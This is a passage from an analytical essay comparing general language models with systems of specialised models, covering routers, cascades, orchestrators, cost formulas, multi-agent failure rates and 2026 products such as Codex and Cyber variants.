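The argument from cost is more recent and concerns agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a job in many steps and calls other software. Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, argue that most of these steps are repetitive and narrow, so small models should handle them by default. They call a model small if it can serve one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters. The paper comes from Nvidia, and some of its evidence concerns Nvidia's own small models and software.

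"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion. As evidence that small models can be good enough, it cites an 8-billion-parameter model from Salesforce that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools. To convert an existing agent, it proposes recording the agent's requests to a large model, grouping similar ones, and fine-tuning a small model for each group on 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

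The saving for the whole agent is smaller than the price difference suggests. If 60 per cent of its calls move to a model that costs a twentieth as much, and all calls are otherwise alike, the bill falls to

0.4 + 0.6/20 = 43 per cent

of what it was. The remaining calls to the large model account for nearly all of that.

Belcak and colleagues address two objections. The first is that a larger model of the same generation understands language better, even on narrow tasks. They reply that developers can fine-tune the small model or let it reason for longer, and that agents break problems into steps so simple that broad understanding adds little. That reply assumes what Ngo doubts. The second objection is that a provider can more easily keep one shared general model in use than many narrow ones. They accept that this could outweigh the savings from small models and call the question unresolved.

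The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) similarly recommends using small models by default and large ones for difficult reasoning, long texts and safety-critical judgements. Neither work supports training specialists from scratch. Both keep a large general model available, and the small models in Belcak and colleagues' plan are general models that a company has fine-tuned.

In *Does one large model rule them all?*, Raghu, Schmidt and Zaharia predict that specialised systems will take over the most valuable work, while general models handle the many miscellaneous small jobs. They argue that where quality is worth a lot, a company will keep fixing the faults that appear in its line of work, using customer feedback and data that it won't share. Their example is the self-driving car, which combines separate components for detecting objects and planning a route.

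OpenAI's coding models are a test of this prediction, since Raghu and colleagues listed coding assistants among the most valuable uses. OpenAI tuned models for coding and then returned to general ones. The software around the model, which opens files and runs tests, is still specialised, so the prediction may hold for whole systems even where it would fail for the models themselves.

The newsletter article *Towards AGI via Specialized Intelligence* is closer to the argument about a size limit. It argues that progress with single large models is stalling and that general intelligence will come from many specialised modules, with a statistical rule to combine their conclusions. Its evidence for the stall is the modest improvement in models such as GPT-5 and Llama 4. That evidence is now out of date because of later results, including the near doubling of OpenAI's scores on the hardest FrontierMath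 problems between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The article's other argument, that an independent check is safer than having a model check itself, doesn't depend on size.

| Forecast | Main reasons for several systems | Does it need a limit on size? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drexler | Safety, testing, engineering practice | No |
| Belcak and colleagues | Cost, speed, consistent output | No |
| Raghu and colleagues | Quality, user feedback, private data | No |
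| *Towards AGI via Specialized Intelligence* | Diminishing returns from larger models, reliability | Partly |

### Routers, cascades and orchestrators

A router reads a request and picks one model to answer it. (The router inside an MoE model makes a similar choice for each token, but among parts of a single model.) The router usually estimates how well each model would answer, then weighs that against the model's price. It has to be much cheaper to run than the models it chooses between, so it often estimates how well they would answer questions that it couldn't answer itself.

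A cascade sends every request to a cheap model first. The system then checks whether the answer is good enough and, if it isn't, sends the request to a more expensive model. It can check the answer by testing it if it is computer code, having a second model grade it, or comparing several attempts by the cheap model.

An orchestrator breaks a large job into pieces, assigns them to other models or to copies of itself, and assembles the results. It is usually a general model, because dividing a job sensibly requires understanding all of it.

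These designs can divide work by subject, but routers and cascades mostly divide it by difficulty. Dividing by subject makes mistakes more expensive, because a specialist may know very little outside its own field. Let a be the specialist's advantage over a general model when the router chooses correctly, and d its disadvantage when the router chooses wrongly. With a router that is right a share r of the time, specialists are better on average if

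r × a > (1 − r) × d

Seto and colleagues' router found the right cluster for 88 per cent of documents. At that accuracy, if specialists score 20 points below the general model on misdirected questions, they have to score at least 2.7 points above it on correctly routed ones to match it overall. The study's 1.3-billion-parameter specialists beat a general model of the same size by 2 points on average, but that figure already includes the router's mistakes, which lowered the scores only slightly because the specialists had shared so much training.

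### When a cascade saves money

Suppose that an answer costs p₁ from the cheap model and p₂ from the expensive one, and that the cheap model fails a share f of the time. Every request pays for the cheap answer, and the failures pay for the expensive one too, so the average cost is

p₁ + f × p₂

This is less than p₂, the cost of always using the expensive model, when

f < 1 − p₁/p₂

If the cheap model costs $1 per thousand answers and the expensive one $10, the cascade saves money as long as the cheap model fails less than 90 per cent of the time. If it fails 30 per cent of the time, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = $4, a saving of 60 per cent. If the cheap model costs $5 instead, the average is $8 and the saving only 20 per cent. The cost of checking answers must be added to p₁, the cheap model's price. If checking costs $1 in the first example, the saving falls to 50 per cent.

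OpenAI's 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 were extremely far apart. With answers of equal length, a cascade that tried GPT-4.1 first would have saved money unless GPT-4.1 failed about 95 per cent of the time or more. But a cheaper model can lose its entire price advantage if its reasoning is ten times as long.

The formula also assumes that the check is always right. In an example with 1,000 questions, the cheap model costs $1 per thousand answers and the expensive model costs $10. The cheap model gets 300 questions wrong, and the expensive model gets only 100 of those 300 wrong and no others. A check that catches 80 per cent of the cheap model's mistakes sends 240 questions to the expensive model. If it also rejects 10 per cent of the 700 correct answers, it sends another 70, for a total of 310. The cost is 1 + 0.31 × 10 = $4.10, compared with $10 for using the expensive model alone.

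But the check misses 60 wrong answers, and the expensive model fails on about 80 of the 240 hard questions it receives. Users get 140 wrong answers, compared with 100 if every question had gone to the expensive model. The cascade costs 59 per cent less but makes 40 per cent more mistakes. Some users will accept that, but a hospital probably won't. Requests that reach the second model also take longer, because the user waits for both models.

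### What the savings have been in practice

The largest reported savings come from tasks where a cheap model is nearly always good enough. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used a cascade to match GPT-4's accuracy at up to 98 per cent lower cost. The 98 per cent saving was on the narrow task of judging the direction of gold prices from news headlines. *RouteLLM* (Ong and colleagues, 2024) used a router to choose between GPT-4 and the much cheaper Mixtral. While keeping 95 per cent of GPT-4's performance, it cut costs by over 85 per cent on a test of conversation, but by only 45 per cent on MMLU and 35 per cent on school mathematics.

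By 2025 the expensive models had improved, and routing saved less money at equal quality. *Beyond GPT-5* (2025) describes Avengers-Pro, a router that grouped questions by meaning and sent each to whichever of eight models had done best on similar questions for its price. It matched the accuracy of GPT-5 at medium effort and cost 27 per cent less. When the researchers gave accuracy more weight than cost, it scored 7 per cent higher than GPT-5. All eight were general models, so a system can benefit from its models' different strengths even if none of them is a specialist. The test questions came from the same benchmarks that the researchers had used to set up the router, so they were easier to route than the public's questions would be.

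*LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared many routing methods on the same 33 models and found that most performed about equally well. Several, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. A perfect router would have done much better than any of them, mostly because they failed to pick a capable model when only a few could answer the question. This failure would especially hurt a system of specialists, since the reason to have specialists is to answer questions that only one model can.

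### What gets lost between models

When one model takes over from another, it has to work from whatever text the first one passes on. A summary leaves out some details. If the first model passes on the whole conversation, the second has to process all of it from the beginning, because it can't use the key-value cache of a model with different weights. Copies of the same model can share a cache, so a handover between them takes less computation than one between specialists.

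Even a small failure rate at each handover can make a long job unreliable. If each of ten handovers succeeds 95 per cent of the time and nobody catches the failures, the whole job succeeds 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent of the time. Cemri, Pan and colleagues sorted the failures of several such systems into 14 types in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Roughly a third of the failures arose between agents, for example when one didn't pass on information that another needed or didn't use what it had received.

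*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 configurations to find when teams do better. On financial analysis, where agents can research different parts of a question at the same time, a team with a central coordinator did 81 per cent better than one agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. The planning result is good evidence for Ngo's objection about tasks that can't be divided, at least for the models of 2025.

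Anthropic reported a similar pattern in June 2025. Its research system, in which Claude Opus 4 directed several copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, beat a single Opus 4 by 90 per cent on the company's own test. But the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. In a related test, Anthropic found that the number of tokens explained most of the differences in performance, so much of the gain may have come from extra computation. Anthropic also thought that most coding tasks had fewer parts that agents could work on at once than research did.

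Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, to act as an orchestrator that assigns tasks to subagents, which were copies of an earlier stage of the same model. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the orchestrator and its subagents scored 78.4 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent for a single agent.

A developer facing a cap on model size could put more computation into each job by dividing the work among several models. These wouldn't need to be specialists, because each could be a copy of the best general model that fits under the cap. Copies add no knowledge that the original model lacks, though, so the cap would still limit how much information the system could use without looking it up.

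### The products of 2026

Companies sell many models under names that suggest a specialist. Most of those whose origins are known started as general models.

| Product | What it appears to be |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | General model tuned for coding |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, built for speed |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | Probably a general K2 model tuned for code |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Probably a general model with different safeguards and some tuning |
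| Kimi K3's subagents | Probably one general model with different instructions |
| Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku | General models of different sizes |
| Microsoft's and Cloudflare's models that choose from fixed options | Narrow models; the origin of their weights is unclear |

OpenAI described GPT-5-Codex, its first coding model based on GPT-5, as a version of GPT-5 further optimised for software work. Later Codex models followed the same pattern.

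The security models are separate mainly to restrict who can use them. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer requests from people who defend computer systems. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has access levels for approved teams, is probably the same kind of product. This split has nothing to do with a cap on model size. Defenders and attackers need much the same knowledge, so a company that wants to sell it only to defenders has to offer two versions or control access in some other way.

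GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best-known product with a router. In ChatGPT, the router chose between two general models, a fast one and a slower one that reasoned at length, based on the difficulty of the request, the tools required and what the user had asked for. The router broke down for several hours on the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

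When it worked, the router gave many more people access to a reasoning model. Altman said the share of free users who used one each day rose from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent. Reasoning answers cost more and took longer, and in December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had removed the router for users of its free and cheapest plans. Those users now got the fast model unless they asked for the reasoning model. OpenAI had said at the launch that it planned to combine the two models into one.

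The best candidates for real specialists are the cheap models from Microsoft and Cloudflare that choose from fixed options. They fit Belcak and colleagues' forecast well, because picking one of a few options is the kind of repetitive step that an agent performs thousands of times. However, they specialise in a form of output rather than a subject, so a model that sorts customers' complaints could also sort legal documents.
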